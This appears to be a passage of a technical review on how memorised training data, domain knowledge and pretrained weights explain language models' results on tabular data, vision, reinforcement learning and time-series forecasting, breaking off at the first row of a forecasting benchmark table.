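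A model may also have learned a dataset's statistics without memorizing its rows. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the name and column names of the California housing dataset and had it generate new rows. The prompt included sample rows from other datasets but none from this one. The correlations between columns matched those in the real data, but the rows weren't copies. It's hard to say whether the correlations came from memory of this dataset or from knowledge of Californian housing.

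### Asking a model to recite a dataset

Bordt and colleagues developed four tests for memorised rows. The tests rely on much of a dataset being random. Even someone who understood diabetes perfectly couldn't work out the exact body mass index of the next patient in a file.

- The header test gives the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test gives it several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the row that follows.
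- The feature completion test removes one distinctive value from a row, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and asks for that value.
- The first token test resembles row completion but checks only the first token of the next row, so that one can compare the model's accuracy with always guessing the most common token.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continued the opening rows of all six popular datasets in the study: Titanic (which passengers survived), Adult (the Income task from TabLLM), diabetes, wine, iris and California housing. GPT-4 could also complete rows from the middle of Titanic, diabetes, wine and iris. In one run it reproduced 22 of 25 random iris rows exactly. On Adult and California housing it could continue only the opening rows, which programmers often print in published notebooks. Five open models could also mostly reproduce only the opening rows, except on iris.

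Neither GPT model could reproduce any of five newer or less accessible datasets. This is weak evidence that they hadn't memorised the data, because a model may have memorised rows that these prompts don't bring out. If a model does reproduce a dataset, that is strong evidence of memorisation, at least when the values are too varied to guess.

### How much does memory raise the scores?

Bordt and colleagues tested whether memorised rows affect predictions by giving GPT-4 20 labelled examples in each of four formats. The original format copies the file and names the dataset. The perturbed format changes a few digits that don't matter for the task and garbles names and ID numbers. The reworded format also replaces column names with synonyms, rounds the numbers and leaves out the dataset's name. The anonymised format renames the columns X1, X2 and so on, and rescales every number. The table shows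 GPT-4's accuracy on the popular datasets, followed by four of the others.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Reworded | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ACS Income (2022 survey) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
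| ACS Travel (2022 survey) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| ICU (intensive care) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

On the five popular datasets, average accuracy fell from 0.89 in the original format to 0.83 in the reworded one, but it didn't fall on the other four. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorisation inflates estimates of few-shot performance. They add that without these controls they might have concluded that GPT-4 often beats conventional methods.

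The size of the inflation varies widely, however. Titanic accounts for 14 of the 20 points lost across the five datasets between the original and perturbed formats. GPT-4 scored 0.96 on Titanic, compared with 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, most likely because it could recall the answer from a passenger's name. GPT-4 could also recite rows from Diabetes, yet it scored only 0.74 there, below logistic regression's 0.78, and changing the digits lowered its score by only one point. So a model that can recite a dataset doesn't necessarily use that ability when it predicts.

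The last column of the table is evidence that domain knowledge also matters. On the four datasets that GPT-4 couldn't recite, removing the names and natural scales lowered average accuracy from 0.70 to 0.55. However, the GPT-4 version used in these accuracy experiments had training data up to December 2023, so it could have seen some of the "new" datasets.

Share prices are an even clearer example, because nobody can forecast them precisely. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the NASDAQ index on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. The average error was 0.07% for 2020, which was in the training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which wasn't. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% in 2022.

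### A test that a learner should fail

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for memorization differently, by removing every example of one class from the prompt and asking the model to classify the removed rows. In the iris dataset, for instance, the prompt might contain two species, labelled 0 and 1, while every test flower belongs to the third, labelled 2. A method that learns only from the prompt can answer only 0 or 1, so it must score zero, as all eight conventional methods did.

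Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for iris and breast cancer, and largely recovered those for wine and a set of banknote measurements. The columns had numbers instead of names, so if Claude recalled the labels from memory, it must have identified the datasets from their values. Garnelo and Czarnecki discarded these four datasets. Of the 11 that remained after all their checks, two were synthetic.

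However, the probe could flag a dataset the model had never seen. The labels are consecutive integers, and the standard prompt in these experiments states that labels start from 0 and mentions a class 1. If the probe used the same wording, a model given only rows labelled 0, followed by test rows that looked quite different, could reasonably answer 1. This guess would be most reliable when the classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in all four flagged datasets. Using arbitrary codes as labels would have prevented this problem.

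Memorisation is still a likely explanation for iris and wine, given the recitation tests on GPT-4. The evidence for it is weaker for breast cancer and banknotes. If the probe wrongly flagged those two, the benchmark lost some of its easiest tasks, and Claude's average score of 0.42 on the rest understates its ability.

### Recognising a dataset without reciting it

Tests for verbatim recall may miss partial memories. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions with five options. The model had to either choose the missing values in a row or tell the genuine row from four altered copies. They counted a dataset as contaminated if the model beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin.

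By this standard, all six open models in their results had prior knowledge of Adult and Titanic, and most had it of iris and a credit dataset. The method flagged none of the models on diabetes, blood donation, mushrooms or a gamma-ray dataset. When Silvestri and colleagues applied the recitation tests to smaller open models, they didn't complete a single row of Adult.

Multiple-choice questions are more sensitive, but they don't separate memory of the dataset from general knowledge. The wrong options combine values at random, so one in Adult might describe a husband as female, which a model could reject without having seen the dataset. Silvestri and colleagues also tested versions with coded names or swapped values, and accuracy on Titanic dropped substantially. But those changes would keep a model from using general knowledge as well as memory. Their threshold is deliberately low, so passing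 it shows only that the model has some relevant prior knowledge.

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, first checked whether a model recognised a dataset and then asked it to fill in missing cells. Models evidently recognise a dataset much more often than they can reproduce its rows. Qwen3-14B recognised 11 of 24 well-known datasets but could rarely restore their contents. On the breast cancer dataset, it got 1% of the cells right, while guessing from the column's frequencies would get 38%. GPT-4o-mini beat guessing by the most on the Adult dataset, where it got 53% right and guessing would get 38.5%.

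### Which earlier results are affected

The best evidence concerns TABULA-8B, because its training tables are public. Gardner and colleagues had found no sign that overlap with the test tables raised its scores. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), Gorla and Puduppully searched the training tables for traces of the ten test datasets with the highest accuracy and found a problem with eight. The training tables contained all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment, including the labels, and TABULA-8B had scored 99.6% on it. For five datasets of share and Bitcoin prices, they contained closing prices that the model was supposed to predict.

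The boundary is less clear in another of the eight, where the task was to name the weekday of an exercise session from its date. None of the test rows appeared in the training tables, but 844 rows in unrelated tables paired 30 November 2021 with Tuesday. Gorla and Puduppully count this as leakage. But knowing the weekday of a date would help with any new table that contains dates, so it is more like domain knowledge than a memorised row, though it doesn't show that the model can find patterns in data.

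They chose the ten datasets with the highest scores, so the rate of eight in ten doesn't apply to the other 155. A broader comparison used a version of Llama 3 with general instruction training and some training in picking one of four numerical ranges. On 12 financial datasets, TABULA-8B beat always guessing the most common range by 66.1 percentage points, and the comparison model by 48.2. On 14 other datasets with the same format, the margins were 6.5 and 6.7 points. Most of TABULA-8B's apparent skill on these tasks was therefore limited to price data, where the answers had leaked or were nearly visible in the other columns. On 119 ordinary classification datasets, TABULA-8B beat a model with only the instruction training by 4.9 points.

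Hegselmann and colleagues also tested TabLLM on well-known datasets, including Adult and California housing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can reproduce the opening rows of both, but this doesn't show that the older T0 model could. If T0 had memorised the California labels, its AUROC of 0.61 with no examples would be surprisingly low. The striking result on Income, which is the Adult dataset, is harder to judge, because more of these tests find memorisation of Adult than of almost any other dataset. GPT-4's results on ACS Income are reassuring. The rows come from a 2022 survey, and including column names and natural scales still raised accuracy by 20 points, which can't be due to memorised rows of Adult.

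In the LIFT experiments, the pretrained GPT-J's high accuracy on the iris dataset could be partly due to recall. The main conclusion still holds, because GPT-J outperformed the randomly initialised network by a similar margin on random clusters of points that no web page contained.

### Altered, private and new data

Changing a few digits is the easiest remedy. It stops a model from finding an exact row, but the model may still identify the dataset and use its statistics. Larger changes risk preventing the model from using legitimate knowledge. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) replaced each number with its decile, a rank from 0 to 9. The language model's performance fell towards chance on the datasets where it had done well, while a logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 in AUROC. The language model may have needed exact values to recall the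 rows, but it could equally have been able to interpret a blood glucose of 180 and not the top decile of an unknown group. The same paper found no clear relation between a dataset's popularity and the model's error, though with 18 datasets it could have detected only a strong one.

Private records, such as the insurance data that supported TabLLM, avoid the problem more thoroughly, but outsiders can't repeat the test. Restricted access may protect less than expected. People had to sign an agreement to download the FICO data, yet both GPT models could reproduce its column names and typical values, though not its rows.

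The best general solution is to test on datasets newer than the training cutoff, like the six that Ma and colleagues included, provided the measurements themselves are new. Removing older material can change how models rank. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth when the ranking included only questions resolved after the cutoffs. Some of that change may be noise, because the number of questions fell from 208 to 94.

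A model can score lower on new datasets because they are harder, so a drop alone doesn't prove that the old score came from memory. Grushina and colleagues compared 24 well-known datasets with eight from after October 2024. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC with no examples fell from 0.731 to 0.664, and Qwen3-14B's from 0.699 to 0.657. But a recent version of TabPFN, given 16 labelled rows, also fell from 0.736 to 0.693, and it can't have memorised published rows because it was pretrained on synthetic tables. Difficulty therefore probably explains much of the drop. New datasets also soon stop being clean tests, because later models may have trained on them. Grushina and colleagues couldn't find enough datasets newer than the training of GLM-4.7 Flash, the newest model in their study.

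Even a dataset with entirely new rows can contain a relation that textbooks have described for decades. In one of the eight datasets, the task is to tell whether a star is a giant or a dwarf from its brightness, colour and distance. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUROC of 0.995 with no examples. Astronomers have separated giants from dwarfs this way for about a century, so the result is good evidence that a model can apply known astronomy to a new table, but much weaker evidence about how it would do on a material whose behaviour nobody has described. On another of the eight, where the task is to predict whether a machine is about to fail, the same model scored 0.545.

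## Reusing weights trained on text for other kinds of data

Memorised rows and familiar column names can help a network only if it reads its input as text. Lu and colleagues gave their frozen GPT-2 bits, image patches and amino acids with no words attached, so neither the rows nor the names could have helped it.

### A frozen GPT-2 on bits, images and proteins

Lu and colleagues mostly used the 12-layer base version of GPT-2, training only the new input and output layers, the position vectors and the normalisation parameters. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they cut each image into 64 patches. With this setup, they trained about 106,000 parameters, nearly half of them in the position vectors.

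They tested this network on seven tasks. In the bit memory task, the network receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half the bits hidden, and has to restore the hidden bits. ListOps consists of nested expressions, such as the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3. MNIST contains handwritten digits. A harder version of CIFAR-10 converts each image to greyscale and feeds in its 1,024 pixels one at a time. In the protein task, the network has to identify which of 1,195 folds a protein has, and the test proteins come from evolutionary groups absent from the training data.

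The table shows test accuracy according to what the frozen weights had learned from. It leaves out the XOR task, which every version solved.

| Frozen weights | Bit memory | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel | Protein fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-2) | 100% | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 38.6% | 12.7% |
| Nothing (random) | 75.8% | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 36.1% | 9.3% |
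| Bit memory | 100% | 35.4% | 97.8% | 62.6% | 36.7% | 7.8% |
| Images | 100% | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 43.0% | 7.5% |

The random network scored 75.8% on bit memory, roughly what it would get by copying the visible bits and guessing the hidden ones, so it probably never learned to find the matching string. GPT-2's weights did better than random ones on every task in the table. Image-trained weights did better than GPT-2's on photographs.

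On proteins, text was the only kind of pretraining that helped. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language, since both consist of discrete units arranged by something like a grammar. However, text pretraining beat random weights by only 3.4 percentage points, and in earlier work an LSTM (an older design for sequences) reached 12% after ordinary training on the protein data. GPT-2's frozen weights also did poorly unless several other parts of the model were trained. Training only the output layer gave a protein score of 2%, training the normalisation parameters as well raised it to 9%, and adding the input layer and position vectors raised it to 13%.

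On CIFAR-10, pretraining helped larger versions of GPT-2 about as much as smaller ones. Accuracy rose with size, reaching 72.1% with 36 layers, but networks of the same sizes with random weights improved by about as much, from 61.7% to 65.7%.

The most surprising claim was that the frozen GPT-2 performed about as well as transformers fully trained on each task. If that were true, training on text would give a network nearly everything it needs to process other sequences, and its attention and feedforward layers would need no further training.

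### What happened when others tuned the learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task except the protein one. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) reran four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They chose the best rate for each condition on separate validation data and averaged three runs. They also fixed the ListOps data. The original code had cut expressions of up to 2,000 tokens down to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long ones impossible to evaluate.

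| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, GPT-2 weights | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained from GPT-2 weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

With tuned learning rates, the frozen GPT-2 lost to full training on all four tasks, even when the fully trained network started from random weights. The original result depended on a learning rate of 0.001, just below the point where full training breaks down. When Lu and colleagues unfroze all of GPT-2 at that rate, it scored 32.9% on CIFAR-10, while Rothermel and colleagues got 77.7% from the same starting weights.

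Pretraining on text still helped. Frozen networks scored higher with GPT-2's weights than with random ones on all four tasks. For fully trained networks, starting from GPT-2's weights raised the score by 5.8 points on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, but not on the other two tasks. On every task except ListOps, a fully trained network that started from GPT-2 was also the quickest to match the frozen GPT-2's score.

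Tuning also changed the apparent value of pretraining. For frozen networks, the advantage of GPT-2's weights over random ones shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST but grew from 2.5 points to 10.5 on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10. The protein advantage of 3.4 points could therefore have grown or shrunk substantially. Rothermel and colleagues didn't retest it because the released code didn't support the protein task. Lu and colleagues did adjust some training settings for proteins, but they appear to have run each condition only once. Their result is little more than a reason to look further at transfer from text to proteins.

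None of these datasets is small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even the reliable gains don't show how much pretrained weights would help on a task with ten labelled examples.

### Better-scaled weights or useful structure?

Several things could explain why text-trained weights make a better starting point than random ones. Training on text might leave the weights at a better scale. It might produce attention patterns useful for any sequence, such as attending to similar earlier items. Or the weights might contain something specific to language that also helps with other kinds of data.

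Lu and colleagues tested the first explanation by measuring the mean and spread of the weights in each layer of GPT-2, then drawing new random weights with the same mean and spread, which keeps only the scale of the originals. On bit memory, the rescaled random network scored 100%, the same as GPT-2. It scored 37.4% on ListOps, about three-quarters of GPT-2's advantage over ordinary random weights, and 11.0% on proteins, half of that advantage. But on CIFAR-10 it scored 56.5%, well below the 61.7% of ordinary random weights.

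They conclude that a better scale can't account for the benefits of training on text. This holds for photographs, but scale explains a good deal of the benefit on the other tasks, including half of the small advantage on proteins. The effect of scale also depends on the learning rate. Rescaling raised the random network's MNIST score from 91.7% to 97.2%, but Rothermel and colleagues reached 98.0% with ordinary random weights by choosing a better learning rate. Some of GPT-2's advantage may therefore come from weights whose scale suits a learning rate of 0.001, rather than from useful structure.

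There is also some evidence for general attention patterns. On bit memory, the frozen GPT-2 attended to the string that resembled the incomplete one, although its attention had not been trained on bits. This is similar to the copying that language models use to find an earlier item in a prompt. On XOR, it attended to the two bits it had to compare, but the random network also learned to do this, though less sharply. Lu and colleagues found no interpretable pattern on the other tasks.

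A test with fewer layers supports the same conclusion. With only the first two layers, and with the output layer and normalisation parameters trained, GPT-2 scored 36% on ListOps and a random network scored 16%. With six layers, the random network nearly caught up, scoring 35% to GPT-2's 38%. GPT-2 evidently needs fewer layers to combine information from different positions. The flaws in the ListOps data affected both networks, so they don't obviously explain the difference.

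### Wikipedia as preparation for controlling a robot

The question of what the weights contain became more pressing when researchers applied weights trained on text to offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to control something, such as a simulated walking robot, entirely from recordings of earlier attempts. A method called the Decision Transformer treats each recording as a repeating sequence of three items: the reward still to come, the robot's state and the action taken. The network learns to predict each action from what came before. To control the robot, the user sets the reward still to come to a high value, and the robot carries out the actions the network predicts. The rewards, states and actions are all numbers, which enter the network through new input layers.

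Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, applied this method to networks already trained on text. One was GPT-2, and the other was a much smaller network that had the original Decision Transformer's design and was first trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the original method averaged 74.7 over nine datasets, the Wikipedia network 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1. A similar network trained to predict image pixels scored only 3.7 because it never learned the task properly.

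The Wikipedia network also came close to its best score in 36 to 48 minutes, compared with about three hours for the original. Reid and colleagues timed their own code against the original developers' code, so the weights may not account for the whole difference. Freezing the weights instead of training them further reduced the Wikipedia network's scores by 19% to 39% on three datasets. The retest by Rothermel and colleagues also found that text-trained weights worked better with further training than when frozen.

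Reid and colleagues attribute the gains to similarities between language and recordings of behaviour, which both have a natural order, whereas an image must be flattened into a sequence. They predicted that everyone would eventually use a pretrained language model for offline reinforcement learning. The comparison with a model pretrained on images is only weak evidence for their explanation, because a score near zero more likely means that the network was hard to train further than that it lacked relevant knowledge.

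*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from a group at New York University, replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next item depends only on the current one. The chain had 100 possible items, and the researchers chose the probabilities of moving between them at random. Over 12 datasets with 20 runs each, the Decision Transformer scored 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after pretraining on Wikipedia and 73.6 after pretraining on the Markov chain, which took a quarter as many steps as pretraining on Wikipedia.

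Making the sequences more like language didn't help. When each item depended on the previous five, the score was 71.8. Raising the number of possible items from 100 to 100,000, closer to a language model's vocabulary size, gave 72.4. Even sequences of independent random draws worked at least as well as Wikipedia. Such sequences contain nothing to learn except that earlier items don't help predict later ones. If pretraining on them helps, the benefit presumably comes from a side effect, such as a change in the size of the weights.

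This shows that offline reinforcement learning doesn't need knowledge from language. It doesn't strictly prove that pretraining on Wikipedia and pretraining on the Markov chain help for the same reason, since similar gains can have different causes. Training on both and checking whether the gains add up would be a more direct test. But Wikipedia's advantage over no pretraining was only 2.2 points in this larger comparison, so knowledge of language could account for little improvement.

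### Pretraining on brackets

Structure mattered in later experiments with meaningless sequences. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by simple programs, then on tasks that each require a basic skill. In one task, the network sees 30 pairs of markers and values and must return the value paired with a given marker. Accuracy was about 10% without the initial training and 98% after initial training on balanced brackets, where every opening bracket needs a closing one of the same type in the right place.

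They also tested the simpler explanations:

- When they shuffled the order of the items in the training sequences, the benefit disappeared.
- When they trained on intact sequences but then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps every value and destroys the arrangement, accuracy dropped dramatically.
- When they skipped the preparation and used a penalty to make attention more sharply focused, they didn't get the same benefit.

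On these tasks, then, the network has to learn particular patterns of computation, which it can do without training on language. Neither the scale of the weights nor sharper attention is enough.

The same preparation helped networks learn language itself. Jiang and colleagues prepared models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with sequences of this kind, which amounted to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the standard training data. The prepared models could reach the same loss as unprepared ones with 55% of the natural-language text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics. If a model normally has to learn these general skills from text, that would help explain why text-trained weights are useful elsewhere, but it would also mean that text is an inefficient way to learn them.

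Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, applied the idea to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They first trained the network on strings of brackets with some closing brackets hidden. To fill in a hidden bracket, the network has to keep track of which brackets are still open. They then replaced the input and output layers and trained the whole network on images as usual. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

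| Preparation before training on images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.52% |
| Properly nested brackets | 71.98% |
| Brackets that may cross | 70.11% |
| Strings followed by an exact copy | 66.44% |
| Nested brackets in shuffled order | 67.22% |
| Nested brackets, with the weights shuffled afterwards | 69.51% |

Shuffled weights kept about one point of the 3.5-point gain, so scale again explains part of the benefit but not most. Learning to copy strings made the network slightly worse at images, although copying is among the most useful things a language model does with a prompt. Training on sequences with no order to learn didn't help either, though it did in offline reinforcement learning. What helps apparently differs between tasks, so a single explanation for all transfer from text is unlikely.

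On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the preparation took 1% of the training budget and raised accuracy from 77.49% to 79.21%. A prepared network could also match the ordinary one with 28% fewer images. This is one of the few results that measure transfer as a reduction in data, but the ordinary network used hundreds of millions of training steps on individual images, so the result is far from the few-shot case.

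The useful structure also seems to fit in a small number of weights. In *Procedural Core*, Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about a million weights on brackets, with one block of weights reused in all the middle layers. They then copied and tiled these weights to fill a vision transformer with 85 million. Accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs, was 79.8%, compared with 77.6% from ordinary random weights and 79.4% from training the full network on brackets.

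A handwritten formula that gives the attention weights a diagonal pattern, like the one in trained networks, did almost as well, reaching 79.5%. The runs varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the formula did not clearly differ from the two bracket methods. A vision transformer can therefore gain about two points on ImageNet from a better starting point that contains no knowledge from text or images. Researchers who report a similar gain from language weights need to show that these starting points, which take less compute, wouldn't have produced it.

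### Starting vision models from language weights

People have tried several ways of putting weights from language models into vision models. *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) added one frozen block from a language model to the end of an image network, with small trained layers on either side, and found that it helped on a range of tasks. More recent experiments replace most of the image network's starting weights with weights from a language model.

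Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, made the most extensive comparison. They gave GPT-2 and the larger Llama 3.2 1B a new input layer for image patches, then trained each network starting from either its language weights or random ones. The table shows test accuracy.

| Network | Starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Random | 86.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
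| GPT-2 | Language | 87.1% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 79.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Language | 89.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Language weights helped in every case. GPT-2's gain on ImageNet was 2.3 points, about the same as the gains from brackets and from the handwritten formula, although the networks and training schedules differ too much for an exact comparison. Llama's gains on the two smaller datasets were much larger, partly because it did so badly from random weights, scoring 6.3 points below the smaller GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 below on CIFAR-100. A large network is hard to train from scratch on 50,000 images, and the language weights may have helped Llama mainly by reducing that difficulty.

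The learning rate is also a concern here. Luo and Shen used 0.001 whenever they compared language weights with random ones, the same rate that had misled Lu and colleagues. They tried other rates only to test an extra training stage of their own. It's hard to know how much of the advantage would remain if the rate were tuned separately for each starting point.

The extra stage is training on images with random labels. The labels have no relation to the images, so the network can only memorise them. On CIFAR-10, GPT-2 memorised 93.9% of the labels when it started from language weights and 34.2% when it started from random weights. The gap nearly disappeared on a dataset with 200 classes, where the figures were 95.3% and 94.2%. A network that can memorise the second dataset surely has the capacity to memorise CIFAR-10, so the gap there probably came from a problem with the training run rather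 than a large benefit from language weights.

Luo and Shen also ran a more informative test of what the network learned from the images during this stage. They froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using real labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74.2% if the network had started from random weights and 82.3% if it had started from language weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 49.1% and 56.3%. Both networks had gone through the same stage, so the difference of seven or eight points comes from the starting weights. The language weights could still have helped by making training easier, rather than through anything specific to language.

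Weights trained on text also help with image tasks other than naming what is in an image. When Luo and Shen put GPT-2 weights into the transformer part of a network that locates objects, its average precision rose from 36.2 to 38.3. In two tests of dividing an image into labelled regions, the standard score rose by 0.7 and 1.8 points.

They included one comparison with pretraining on something other than text, using Chronos, a model with a language-model design trained on time series.

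| Starting weights | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | 76.2% | 60.4% | 87.1% |
| Chronos (time series) | 79.7% | 58.1% | 88.2% |

Luo and Shen conclude that language weights work better than time-series weights. The language weights were more accurate on the training images, but the time-series weights were more accurate on the test images for two of the three datasets. The two networks also have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data. Still, the results don't support the idea that language is a special source of weights for vision.

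They also found that the later layers need little further training. When they trained only the first five of GPT-2's 24 layers on images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.5%, compared with 87.1% when they trained everything. They take this as a sign that language training leaves useful structure in the early layers, but the experiment changed those layers, so it is better evidence about the later ones, which kept their language weights and still worked. In the bracket experiments, most of the benefit also came from later layers: transferring only the last four of 12 gave 71.66% on CIFAR-100, nearly all of the gain. Confirming that the same holds for language weights would require freezing random weights in those later layers and measuring how much accuracy falls.

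Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, started a vision transformer from the weights of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. It did better on ImageNet than one started from random weights, both when the transferred layers were frozen and when the whole model was trained. They attribute the improvement to the language model's semantic knowledge. But they report no comparison in this experiment with shuffled weights or with weights trained on meaningless sequences, such as brackets, so the improvement may not come from semantics.

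Other experiments in the same paper give better evidence that meaning can matter. Gupta and colleagues trained a shared network on both images and text about the image classes. With one labelled image per class, this raised average accuracy over nine datasets from 45.5% to 51.4%, while adding data on unrelated subjects gave no improvement. But they also initialized the classifier from text descriptions of each class, which gave the network direct information about what the labels meant. This setup is closer to recall through names than to reusing weights on data without words.

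*Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports a negative result for an image network that learns by predicting captions. Starting the network from the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, gave no better visual features than starting from scratch. The main versions of the network train on billions of captioned images, and with that much data the starting weights may make little difference.

Luo and Shen argue that language weights would be most valuable in fields such as medical imaging, where text is plentiful and labelled images are scarce. Their datasets have tens of thousands of labelled images or more, so this is still untested. A convincing test would start the same network from GPT-2's weights, from those weights shuffled within each layer, and from weights trained on brackets, then train each version on a few hundred images with its own tuned learning rate. If GPT-2's weights did best,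 the scale of the weights and generic practice with sequences would not be enough to explain the advantage.

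## Time series forecasting as a test of transfer

Lu and colleagues applied their frozen GPT-2 to images and proteins, which have little in common with sentences. Time series look more promising for transfer because they are sequences in a fixed order, such as hourly readings of electricity demand, and forecasting the next reading resembles predicting the next token.

Researchers have used language models to forecast time series in two ways. One is to write the readings as digits in a prompt and have an unchanged model continue the string, which relies on the model learning from the numbers in the prompt. The other is to convert stretches of the series into vectors with a small trained layer and pass them through the pretrained network, which relies on reusing the network's weights. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the language model contributes anything in the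 second method, and their experiments overlap enough to compare.

### Continuing a string of digits

An earlier method had phrased forecasting as a question in English. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, gave the model only numbers. At a precision of two decimals, the values 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". The method drops the decimal points because the precision is fixed, and adds spaces so that GPT-3's tokeniser uses one token per digit. Without the spaces, the tokeniser would split 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could change the whole split. Llama 2 already uses one token per digit, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

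They also rescaled each series so that a chosen percentile of its values, rather than the maximum, equals 1. A few values in the history then have an extra digit, which gives the model a precedent for forecasting values larger than any in the prompt.

The model continues the string about 20 times. The median of these samples at each step is the forecast, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Because the model produces each number digit by digit, its samples can cluster around two separate values, which a single bell curve can't represent. A common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

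CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual value, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than z, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. If the actual value is 10, and half of the samples are 10 and half are 14, the score is 4 × 0.5², or 1. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 12 in this example would score 2.

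On three benchmarks covering 29 datasets, GPT-3 or Llama 2 70B ranked first or second in mean absolute error. The competitors included ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and neural networks trained on each task's data. Gruver and colleagues attributed this result to the language models' tendency to produce simple and repetitive continuations, which suits data with daily or yearly cycles. The result was surprising in 2023, but pretraining was not yet common in forecasting, so only the language models had learned from anything beyond the task's own data.

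The method was also fragile. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues blame this on how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and on its later training from human feedback, which seems to have made its uncertainty estimates less reliable. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding random noise to a series before writing it as digits improved the forecasts, including on two new datasets that the models can't have seen in training. Noise removes information, so the models had presumably been reacting to accidental features of the digits. Some of the improvement may come from taking the median over many slightly different prompts.

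### Prompted models and dedicated forecasters in 2026

Forecasting now has its own pretrained models, such as Chronos and its successors, which are trained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new one without further training. There is no good evidence that a prompted language model beats them when it is given only the series itself. A 2026 review by Xu, Tang and colleagues, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, concluded that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasters.

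Small language models do far worse. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, prompted the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B to predict the next value in 1,000 segments of real time series. Its mean absolute error was 213.5, compared with 13.4 for Chronos-2 and 14.9 for ARIMA. However, results from a model this small are weak evidence of how well the leading models would perform.

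The leading models have done better where a forecast depends on other variables. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the history contains episodes in which one to five driving variables move away from their normal values and the target responds. The model receives the future values of those drivers and forecasts the target. In half of the design, the future episode repeats a past one, and in the other half, the drivers go beyond any values in the history. The score, called skill, is the percentage reduction in error compared with repeating the last value.

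| Model | All tasks | Repeated episodes | New values, five drivers | Time per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 19% | 270 s |
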